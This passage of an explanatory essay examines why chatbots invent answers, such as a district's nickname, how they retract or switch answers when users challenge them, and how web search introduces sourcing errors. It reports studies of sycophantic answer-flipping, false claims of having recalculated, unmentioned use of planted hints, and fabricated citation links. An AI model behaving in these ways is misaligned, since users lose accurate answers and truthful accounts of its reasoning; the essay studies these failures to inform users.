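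Some of this scoring has now entered a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. If $C$ is a model's accuracy and $H$ its hallucination rate, both as fractions, these weights imply that an extra guess raises the index only when its chance of being right is above

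$$\frac{1}{3-2C-H}$$

For Gemini 4 Carbon, this threshold is about 58%. It is at least one third for every model, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right lowers any model's score on average. However, another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives credit only for correct answers.

None of these scores measures how often a model will invent a district's nickname. The six domains cover professional and academic knowledge, not what people call the streets where they live, and the questions are drawn from published sources. Every question also has a correct answer, whereas some districts have no nickname. The instructions encourage the models to abstain, which an ordinary user's question does not. On SimpleQA, changing the instructions cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, so a model that often abstains on AA-Omniscience might still give a nickname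 for Lower Quarry.

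## What happens when the user challenges the answer

In the constructed example, the user says they have never heard anyone say "the Kilns", and the chatbot apologises and offers "the Dip" instead. A chatbot answering without web search has nothing to check a nickname against, so this reply doesn't show that it found a mistake, even though it looks like a correction. Models often withdraw correct answers too when challenged. They can also retract an answer without being challenged, though they rarely do.

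### Retraction without a challenge

An unprompted retraction might read, "Locals call it the Kilns. Actually, that isn't right." Yang and Jia measured how often three small chat models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, do this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025). They used questions that models often get wrong, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model had once answered "Hillary Clinton", the researchers put that answer back into the conversation as the model's own and let it continue writing.

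They kept only those wrong answers that the model could identify as wrong. When they asked separately where Clinton was born, for example, the model had to name somewhere other than New York. The models therefore had the information they needed to retract every wrong answer in the test, but they retracted few of them:

| Model | Wrong answers retracted: people with a given birthplace and profession | Wrong answers retracted: children of a named parent |
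|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

When the models retracted an answer, it was wrong between 77% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. An unprompted retraction is therefore a useful warning, but users can't assume an answer is right because the model didn't retract it.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 2,400 answers to unrelated questions, half right and half wrong. They then applied it to each model's activity just after its own answer. The probe was poor at telling whether these answers were true, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. Yang and Jia call what it measures the model's momentary "belief". After answering "Hillary Clinton", a model could show activity similar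 to that after a true answer, even though it gave a different birthplace for her when asked directly.

When they then steered the models' activity towards the pattern for wrong answers, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers. Steering it the other way reduced the rate almost to zero. This is good evidence that the "belief" helps cause retraction. However, the 70% includes correct answers, so steering made the models retract more without making them better at choosing what to retract.

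A model may fail to retract a wrong answer partly because it stops writing too soon. On the birthplace questions, Llama ended its reply immediately after 74% of its answers, which left no room for a retraction. When the researchers added the word "is" after the answer, Llama had to continue, and it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the questions about parents.

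A model that has invented a nickname is usually less able to detect its error than these models were. Clinton's birthplace contradicts the answer "Hillary Clinton", but a model that was never trained on text about Lower Quarry has no fact that contradicts "the Kilns". At most, it may detect that the district's name is unfamiliar. Yang and Jia also left out reasoning models, which often write things like "Wait, no" while working towards an answer, so the low retraction rates they found may not apply to those models.

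### "Are you sure?"

Chatbots retract answers much more often when a user asks them to. The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) described in *Are You Sure?* They gave ten models seven tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. A simulated user then sent one of five challenges, none of which contained evidence. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. Accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 17 percentage points.

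The wording of the challenge made a large difference. "Are you sure?" led to a change in 27% of conversations, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" did so in 57%. The Tarnwick user's challenge is closer to the stronger version, because it gives a reason to doubt the name.

All ten models are now old, but some newer ones are just as unstable. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning in *Certainty robustness* (2026). They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate conversation, with "You are wrong!" The table shows how many answers were correct before and after each challenge.

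| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 of its 133 correct answers after the mild question, but only 30 after the flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 9 after the question and 93 after the contradiction. A user who has learned how one chatbot reacts to doubt can't assume that another will react the same way.

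Saadat and Nemzer attribute Gemini's steadiness to confidence that matches its accuracy, but their evidence is weak. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the rating to its score for a right answer and subtracted it for a wrong one. Gemini scored 13,795. A model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would score 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. Gemini may therefore have rated its confidence near 100 on every answer, right or wrong, and a chatbot that does this might stick to "the Kilns" as firmly as to a correct sum.

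Tran's *Not One Belief* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions. These are closer to the nickname case than mathematics problems are, since a model can rework a mathematics problem when challenged. The model answered without searching and got 119 right. After the user wrote "I think that's wrong", 71 of those 119 answers became wrong, while only 12 of the 81 wrong answers became right. The scoring looked for the correct answer in the reply, so a reply that withdrew an answer without offering another also counted as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and larger ones may do better.

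### Why a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Chatbots sometimes repeat a mistake several times and sometimes abandon a correct answer at the first sign of doubt. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these tendencies. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, such as Ban Pa Sak. They then sent a second message with an answer attributed to another language model and that model's claimed accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They had invented the other model, so they could make its answer agree or disagree with Gemma's, or leave it blank. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only the letters "xx".

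Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, Gemma changed it 39.2% of the time when it was visible and 85.0% when it was hidden. The researchers then repeated the test but told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. So a visible answer makes a model stick to it only if the text presents the answer as the model's own.

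The researchers tested whether Gemma overreacted to disagreement by comparing its change in confidence with the change probability theory requires. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other option. The two cancel out, so the model's confidence should fall to 50%. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, that would lower the model's confidence to about 18%. After advice that agreed with it, Gemma's confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

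Gemma was swayed even by advice no better than a coin toss. When its first answer was hidden and an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed with it, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%. GPT-4o was also swayed by disagreement, and it tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. OpenAI's o1-preview kept to its visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its reaction to disagreement because they had no access to the probabilities they needed.

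In the Tarnwick conversation, "the Kilns" stays visible as the chatbot's own answer. If the results carry over, the chatbot will probably repeat the name when the user just asks again, and may drop it when the user objects. They might not carry over, because they come from choices between two numbers, with advice from a program with a stated accuracy. Here the question is about a nickname, and the objection comes from a user who has never heard it.

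### Telling users what they seem to want

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they seem to want to hear, even when this makes its answers worse. One common explanation is that people rating replies during post-training prefer agreeable ones. Kumaran and colleagues think sycophancy could explain Gemma's reaction to disagreement, but they point out that it would not by itself explain why the model stuck to its own answers when they were visible, or why it gave so much more weight to disagreement than to agreement.

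Studies also conflict on when the behaviour arises. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), one group found that small base models abandon answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Another found that the tendency to give way grows mainly when developers train a model on people's preferences. The paper suggests that part of the conflict comes from the measurements. How often a model changes its answer depends on both how strongly the user's words influence it and how strongly it favoured the original answer. In the earlier constructed figures, "Kilns" was only slightly more probable than "Dip", so it would take very little influence to change the answer to "Dip".

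*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 moral questions. It compared each conversation in which the user challenged the answer with an otherwise identical one without the challenge, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the study measured changes of verdict rather than errors.

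Models that changed their verdict when a user stated an opinion were not especially likely to change it when a user expressed doubt. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case. Across ten of the models, the effect was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided. A chatbot that would give different nicknames on different tries is in a similar position, although moral questions don't closely resemble questions about Lower Quarry.

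A chatbot can easily repeat an answer that the user suggests. When Tran's simulated user stated a false answer, without saying that the model was wrong, Qwen changed 77 of its 119 correct answers to wrong ones. If the Tarnwick user asked, "Isn't it called the Dip?", a "yes" from the chatbot would be very weak evidence that the name is right.

#### When a challenge helps

A challenge can improve a model's answers if the reply gives it room to work something out. Ook Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested four small models on multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The length of the reply changed the results for Qwen3-4B:

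| Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |

Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge pays off. If a model corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy rises only if it started below

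$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

With longer replies, this limit was about 76% for Qwen3-4B, and its initial accuracy was 66%.

Huang and Zhang found that some larger models also recalculate when challenged. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out intermediate values in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% after most of the civil challenges. At least 84% of the replies with written calculations reached the right conclusion. By contrast, a longer reply to the Tarnwick user might give more reasons for a name, but none would show what residents say.

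### What a retraction proves

A retraction is evidence of a mistake only if the chatbot withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose it withdraws 80% of its wrong answers and 50% of its right ones when challenged. The user has no idea whether "the Kilns" is right, so they start by giving it a 50% chance of being wrong.

Out of 200 such answers, 100 would be wrong and 100 right. When challenged, the chatbot would withdraw 80 of the wrong ones and 50 of the right ones, so 80 of the 130 withdrawn answers, or 62%, would be wrong. It would stand by 20 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 20 of those 70, or 29%, would be wrong. A retraction would therefore raise the chance that an answer is wrong from 50% to only 62%. If the chatbot stood by its answer, that chance would fall to 29%.

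In general, if $q$ is the initial suspicion, $w$ the share of wrong answers the model withdraws and $r$ the share of right answers it withdraws, the suspicion after a retraction is

$$\frac{wq}{wq + r(1-q)}$$

The FlipFlop experiment provides real values for $w$ and $r$. The table applies them to an initial suspicion of 50%, counting any change of answer as a withdrawal.

| Model | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Suspicion after a change | Suspicion after standing firm |
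|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3% | 10.4% | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.7% | 54.9% | 59% | 31% |
| Claude 2 | 69.7% | 53.4% | 57% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.5% | 58.8% | 52% | 47% |

GPT-4 seldom changed its answers, so a change was stronger evidence that the first answer was wrong. Llama 2 changed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so a change was almost no evidence of an error. These rates are averages over several tasks and challenges, and none come from questions about local names.

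A retraction is sometimes evidence that the first answer was right. When the user stated the opposite view on Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more readily, by 51.1 points. A retraction can therefore have opposite implications for whether the first answer was right, even in two models from the same company.

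The result also depends on how suspicious the user was to begin with. A user who asks about an obscure district has good reason to start above 50%, since the model probably never read the name. If the user starts at 90%, the same illustrative rates put the suspicion at 94% after a retraction and 78% after the chatbot stands firm, so "the Kilns" would probably be wrong even if the chatbot insisted on it.

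### Where the replacement comes from

After the challenge, the chatbot says locals "actually" call the district the Dip. "Actually" suggests that the chatbot has looked again and found the real name, but the user's message contained no information about what residents call it.

If the challenge only rules out "Kilns", its 12% in the constructed figures is split among the other names in proportion to their existing probabilities. "Dip" rises from 9% to 10.2% and "Bottoms" from 8% to 9.1%. Every name on the list is false, so the replacement is false too. The "corrected" references Emsley received followed the same pattern.

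Tran's results suggest that replacement answers are often wrong even when a correct one exists. After the bare challenge, 69 of Qwen's 81 wrong answers were still wrong, though some of these may have been the original answer repeated. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn repaired only two of the 81. Tran then tested several follow-up messages on larger sets of persistent errors from four models. Under the scoring he had fixed in advance, every message that lacked the correct answer repaired fewer than 15% of them. Most of the errors disappeared when the user supplied the correct answer, but a user who needs to ask wouldn't have it.

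The only correct retraction for Lower Quarry would end without a name, for example "I don't know of a nickname for Lower Quarry."

### "I made that up"

The user might then ask, "Did you make that up?" If the chatbot replies "Yes, I made that up", it is right in the constructed example, where the answer was invented. But the model is again only continuing a text. That text now includes an accusation, and people often respond to accusations with an apology, so the model could write the same confession about a correct answer.

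Apologies are also a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Cohere's Command-XL model apologised in 43.0% of conversations but changed its answer in only 14.7%. Claude 2 apologised in 13.5% and changed its answer in 56.5%. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet gave up only 19.7% of its right answers.

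A chatbot's claim to have checked its answer can be just as unreliable. Huang and Zhang describe a conversation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had correctly traced a calculation through 54 rounds. When the user disagreed, the model wrote that it would recalculate, then gave a new, wrong value without showing any calculation.

#### Can a model report why it was wrong?

A confession could still be informative if something inside the model caused it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a self-report counts as introspection only if it has a causal connection to the internal state it describes. The confession would meet this standard if an internal signal that "Lower Quarry" was unfamiliar led the model to write "I made that up", but not if the user's accusation alone produced the words. The user can't tell from the sentence which of these happened.

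Research on whether models can report their own states gives mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that an outside observer lacked. In another study, though, models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey also reports that when researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

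*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that models can describe their internal states accurately but do so inconsistently, and that some apparent introspection is confabulation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) points out that an explanation can sound convincing without having any link to the process that produced the answer. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses evidence that a model may contain information about its own errors that does not affect its self-assessment. In a related case, Yang and Jia's models could identify many of their errors in a separate conversation but did not retract them.

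In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 did worst in the basic version of the task, with 23% of its matches correct and an average stated confidence of 88%. Afterwards, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations.

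That explanation may well be correct, because the model usually attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to one of the adults. The poor scores don't disprove it, since each session was separate and the model couldn't learn from its earlier explanations. But a user who read only the explanation might overestimate the model's judgment. The study used only three pieces of writing, so it can't show how common this is.

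An explanation can also add a new false claim. The chatbot might tell the Tarnwick user that it had confused Lower Quarry with a district in a neighbouring town that people there call "the Kilns". This would sound more honest than the original answer, but the user would now have to check whether that district exists.

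## How errors made with web search differ from invention

The chatbot had no source for "the Kilns" or "the Dip". If the user turns on web search and asks again, a wrong answer may well have a source, such as a page about another town or a resident's joke. In a retrieval failure, the system misses the right page, finds the wrong one or misreads what it finds. The user can often catch this kind of error by opening the link, but an answer invented without web search has no link to check.

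### From the question to the links

When search is available, the model either calls the search tool or answers directly. If it searches, it writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of results, each with a title and a snippet (a few lines of text from the page). The model can open some of the pages or rely on the snippets. It then writes its reply as before, but the text it continues now includes whatever the search returned. It can still use what it learned in training, and it doesn't have to take every claim from a page.

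The table follows the constructed question about Lower Quarry through these stages. Each row imagines a different set of web pages about Tarnwick.

| Stage | Constructed answer | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes no search | "Locals call it the Kilns." | No links, and no notice of a search | Tell the chatbot to search |
| The search finds nothing relevant | "Lower Quarry has no nickname." | Links only to general pages about Tarnwick | Treat the question as open |
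| The search finds a place of the same name | "Locals call it the Pits", from a page about a Lower Quarry in another county | The page names a different town or county | Check the location on the page |
| The search finds a false or joking page | "Locals call it Little Venice", from a post mocking the drains | A single page, with no sign that anyone else uses the name | Look for an independent source |
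| The model misreads a good page | "Locals call it the Kilns", from a page that uses the name for the streets behind the station | The name is on the page but belongs to another district | Read the whole paragraph around the name |
| The citation does not support the sentence | "Locals call it the Kilns", with a link to the council's page on Lower Quarry | The name is nowhere on the page | Treat the claim as having no source |
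| The model fills a gap from memory | A page confirms the name, and the model adds "after the old brickworks" | The link supports only part of the answer | Check each claim separately |

Only the first and last stages can produce a pure fabrication, meaning a false claim that comes entirely from the model. If a search finds nothing and the chatbot gives a name anyway, it is answering from memory. When the linked page doesn't support a claim, the error is harder to classify, because the model could have taken the claim from a different page or made it up.

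### When the system makes no search

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a test by Sahil Kale in which four models used their built-in search on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it. They answered the rest, between one in sixteen and one in eight, from training alone. A user with search turned on can easily assume that every answer used it.

### When there is nothing to find

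In April 2025, people discovered that they could type an invented saying into Google, add the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes the best-known example, "You can't lick a badger twice", which AI Overviews explained as a warning that you can't trick someone twice. It gave this explanation even though the search had correctly found no such saying and the same results page showed a notice that nothing matched the exact phrase.

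The programmer Willison (2025) made up the saying "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and was given an explanation about harmless, well-meaning people who can't stop a disaster. The error was to present this reading as the meaning of an established saying. The reading was not unreasonable, since the words of a saying give some clue to what it could mean. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* also attributes the error to the system treating the phrase as real. The question "What do locals call Lower Quarry?" could likewise lead a chatbot to answer as if a local name exists, with or without a search.

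Google told Android Authority that when a search has a false premise, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available. It calls a topic with little reliable content a "data void", and said it had made AI Overviews less likely to appear for such searches. Google's May 2024 post *AI Overviews* had already used the term for the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which few web pages address seriously.

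People shared these examples because they were funny, so they don't show how often AI Overviews made such errors. Google has also changed the system since. But a small district's nickname is very likely to be a data void, so a search that finds no nickname doesn't prove that the district has none.

### A different place with the same name

A search for a local name can also return something real from the wrong place. *Identifying Origins of Place Names via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Horde Vo, Duckham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to find out who or what 248 streets in Melbourne were named after. The researchers checked its answers against the official register of place names, which gave an origin for 230 of the streets.

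The system first searched DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, for entries containing the street's name. A ranking model then picked the ten entries that best matched the question, and Llama 2, an early chat model, chose one of them and wrote the answer.

Most of the right answers were lost before Llama 2 wrote anything. The search returned entries for 222 of the 248 streets, but those entries mentioned the true origin of only 93 streets (37.5% of the 248). The ranking model kept the right entry in its top ten for only about half of those 93. Some origins were probably impossible to find, since the register lists 68 of the streets as commemorating local people, such as a merchant or landowner, without naming them.

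Horde Vo and colleagues call the misleading results "mirages", real things that look relevant but belong somewhere else. For example, Melbourne's Batman Street is named after John Batman, who had a role in founding the city and in massacres of Indigenous Australians, but a general database is likely to contain far more about the superhero. Naming the city and country in the question did not reliably filter out distant candidates, even after the researchers trained the ranking model further on geography. Llama 2 also favoured sportspeople, especially from football and rugby.

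Llama 2 replied that it had no relevant information only once or twice, although the search results lacked the true origin for 129 of the 222 streets. Current models would probably be better at recognizing poor results, but they can't choose an entry that the search didn't find.

Searching sometimes led to wrong answers to simple questions. Without the database, GPT-4o-mini correctly explained the street names Plover Lane (a plover is a bird) and Bridleway Walk, which the search system got wrong. But it gave useful answers only when the origin was common knowledge, and it found fewer origins overall than the search system.

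Users can find a mirage more convincing than an invention because it can come with a real source. If a different town has a Lower Quarry whose residents call it the Pits, the chatbot can link to a genuine local history page about that town that uses both names.

### False pages and jokes

Willison complained in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* (2024) that AI Overviews repeated articles from the Onion, a satirical newspaper, and jokes from the forum site Reddit. The problem is worse for nicknames because many real ones began as jokes. A system that ignored every humorous post about Tarnwick would avoid some false nicknames but could also miss a genuine one.

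Companies and users sometimes disagree about whether repeating a false page counts as hallucination. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reports that a Google executive defended a disputed statistic from Gemini as not technically a hallucination, since several websites gave the same figure. If Gemini took the figure from those sites, the executive was right that the model hadn't invented it. But the figure could still be false, because the sites may have copied it from one another.

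#### How an invented spring became a source

The page that sent travellers to look for invented hot springs in Weldborough, Tasmania, was online for months before the press noticed it. Saueurs's *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* reports that the tour company posted it in July 2025. Its list of the "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026" included both the invented springs and the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs. Kristy Probert, the hotel owner, told CNN that the enquiries began in September. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* (2026) dates the earliest known news report, from Australia's public broadcaster, to 21 January 2026.

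By then, Probert had met a group of 24 drivers from the mainland who had detoured to bathe in the springs. The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* says that the town has 33 permanent residents and that hundreds of tourists reportedly came. Nobody seems to have counted them, but Probert's estimate of at least two or three arrivals a day would add up to hundreds within a few months.

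It is not known which program wrote the post or whether it used web search. If it made up the springs, that was the fabrication. A chatbot that later found the post and recommended the springs would have committed a retrieval failure, because it would have relied on a source, one made plausible by the company's real tours. These reports include no case of a chatbot doing so. The travellers could all have read the post themselves or heard about the springs from someone who had.

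The same thing could happen with a nickname, and the error would be much less likely to be corrected. Suppose the Tarnwick user believes the first answer and writes "Lower Quarry, known locally as the Kilns" in an advertisement for a flat. The next person to ask a chatbot with web search may get "the Kilns" with a working link. If developers later collect the advertisement as training data, a future model may give the name without searching. People noticed the error about the springs because visitors drove to a remote town and found only a freezing river, but a false nickname might never inconvenience anyone that much.

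### Good pages that the model misreads

A system can also find the right page and still get the answer wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a local example from a New York Times investigation. Someone asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. AI Overviews found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River, when the correct answer was the Little River. In another example, it found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

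In many cases, the model searches the web but never opens a page. Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for, so an answer that is out of date suggests that the model relied on memory or an old source. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it used its own web search.

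In one of these cases, the researchers told Luna the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. It replied that he was, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

The researchers then gave Luna and six setups of freely downloadable models the same ten search results for each question. The results always included a page with the right answer. When a model opened no page, its answer was out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the models. Qwen3-8B, for example, opened no page in 76.0% of cases, more than any other model, and was also the least accurate.

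A separate test with 50 outdated claims about sport gives better evidence that reading the page matters. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page among the search results, it accepted 14 of the claims, and it hadn't opened any page in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the page directly into its prompt, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50.

Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors out of 49 to 8, so it still made mistakes even when given the right page. To see why, the researchers gave it a prompt that stated a player's old club, followed by a current page that named the new one. They then measured how strongly each layer of the model favoured each club. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the page had still affected its calculations. Some of the upper layers favoured the new club, but the last few favoured the old one.

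This could matter if the Tarnwick user turns on web search halfway through the conversation. "The Kilns" would already be in the conversation, much like the old club in the researchers' prompt, and the chatbot might repeat it even after finding a page that gives a different name. This is an inference, since the experiment covered only football transfers.

### Links that do not support the sentence

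A chatbot with web search can link to a page that doesn't support its claim, even though the link looks like evidence that the claim came from there. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions from expert forums to ten models with web search, downloaded the pages the models cited, and compared 761,495 citations with the sentences they were meant to support. In 30.6% of cases, the sentence distorted the page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model.

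The models that reported their sources most faithfully didn't always choose the best ones. The Claude Haiku model cited an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, 30.1% of the time. GPT-5 did so only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to. A link to an official website therefore doesn't guarantee that the website contains the claim.

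Another language model made the comparisons, though it agreed well with human markers on samples of 200. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses. Forums often blocked downloads, which matters for nicknames because residents may use them in forum posts. An unsupported citation also doesn't prove that the claim is false, since the chatbot may have attached the wrong link to a true statement.

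Journalists found similar faults in answers about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They reported at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of all answers and 72% of Gemini's, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

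These percentages include problems other than fabrication. A missing attribution counts as a sourcing problem even if the answer is true. The broadcasters were judging products that compete with their own news services. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, a category that includes both invented details and outdated information. According to ASIS International, some answers also presented satire or opinion as fact.

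The study found at least one kind of clear fabrication. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT made up credible-looking links to pages that had never existed, and that the assistants declined to answer only 0.5% of the questions. A broken link doesn't prove fabrication, though, because website owners also move and delete real pages.

#### Correct answers with unsupported details

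A search-assisted answer can get the main point right and still contain claims that its sources don't support. The New York Times asked Oumi, a company that makes AI models for checking claims, to test Google's AI Overviews on the questions from SimpleQA. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) covers 1,609 answers from early 2026, when Google was using Gemini 3. About 91% of the answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. The sources supported 67% of individual claims.

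Webb also compares Gemini 3 with Gemini 2, which Google had used a few months earlier. The share of answers that were correct but contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. The Decoder presents these figures as shares of the correct answers only, but Webb's breakdown shows that they are shares of all answers. Oumi could compare only 158 questions across both versions, so the apparent decline in support rests on a fairly small sample.

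Oumi may also have counted some supported claims as unsupported. It checked each claim against the passages that AI Overviews linked to, and Webb acknowledges that Gemini could have used other parts of those pages or sources it didn't show. Google said the study had "serious holes", including errors in SimpleQA and questions unlike those people search for. Oumi sells tools for building models that check claims, like the one it used, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

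Details that the model adds from memory aren't always wrong. In the Melbourne study, the search results for Athenaeum Place didn't mention the goddess Athena, but Llama 2 correctly linked the name to her because the street's name contains the clue and Athena is famous. "The Kilns" gives a model much less information to use.

### Whether search helps with local questions

Web search makes models much more accurate on well-documented facts. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong. In Walters and colleagues' study, Luna correctly answered 23.3% of a set of questions without searching. When the researchers supplied search results for similar questions, the seven setups scored between 85.8% and 95.4%, excluding replies that gave no answer.

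In both tests, the answer was somewhere on the web. *HalluHard* also cites evidence that models hallucinate more about subjects without a Wikipedia page, which would include most small districts.

Gao and colleagues tested two models with and without search on their questions about American counties. The first two columns below cover the non-numerical questions. The share of wrong answers is the share answered minus the share correct.

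| Model | Non-numerical: correct | Non-numerical: wrong | Numerical: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 53.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 57.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 47.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 34.9% | 12.8% |

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on non-numerical questions by 4.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 13.6 points, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it. Search didn't change Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on numerical questions. The paper reports a gain of 5.3 points for Gemini on those questions, which also matches a comparison with Flash.

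Gemini's smaller gain in correct answers understates how much search helped it. It answered every non-numerical question without search but declined 8.3% of them with search. Its wrong answers fell by 12.6 percentage points, partly because it got more questions right and partly because it declined some. For a user who wants to avoid a made-up nickname, that drop matters more than the gain in correct answers.

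GPT-4.1 also abstained more often with search, on 7.1% of the non-numerical questions, but its accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Abstention could explain at most 7.1 points of that fall, even if the model would have answered all of those questions correctly without search. Search must therefore have led it to give wrong answers to some questions it had previously got right.

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 was worse at combining search results with information from its training. The sources may have contributed too, because search engines index small news outlets and local forums poorly. A search for a question like that could easily return a page about the wrong town. Another, simpler cause may be the 256-token limit the researchers set on replies, since a model that began by describing its search results might have run out of space before answering.

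Search raised GPT-4.1's score on numerical local questions from 6.2% to 15.5%, probably because official websites publish many of the figures, but lowered its score on non-numerical ones. Official websites are unlikely to publish what residents call Lower Quarry, so the fall on non-numerical questions is more relevant to nicknames. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may use search results better.

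## Tests a user can run inside the chat

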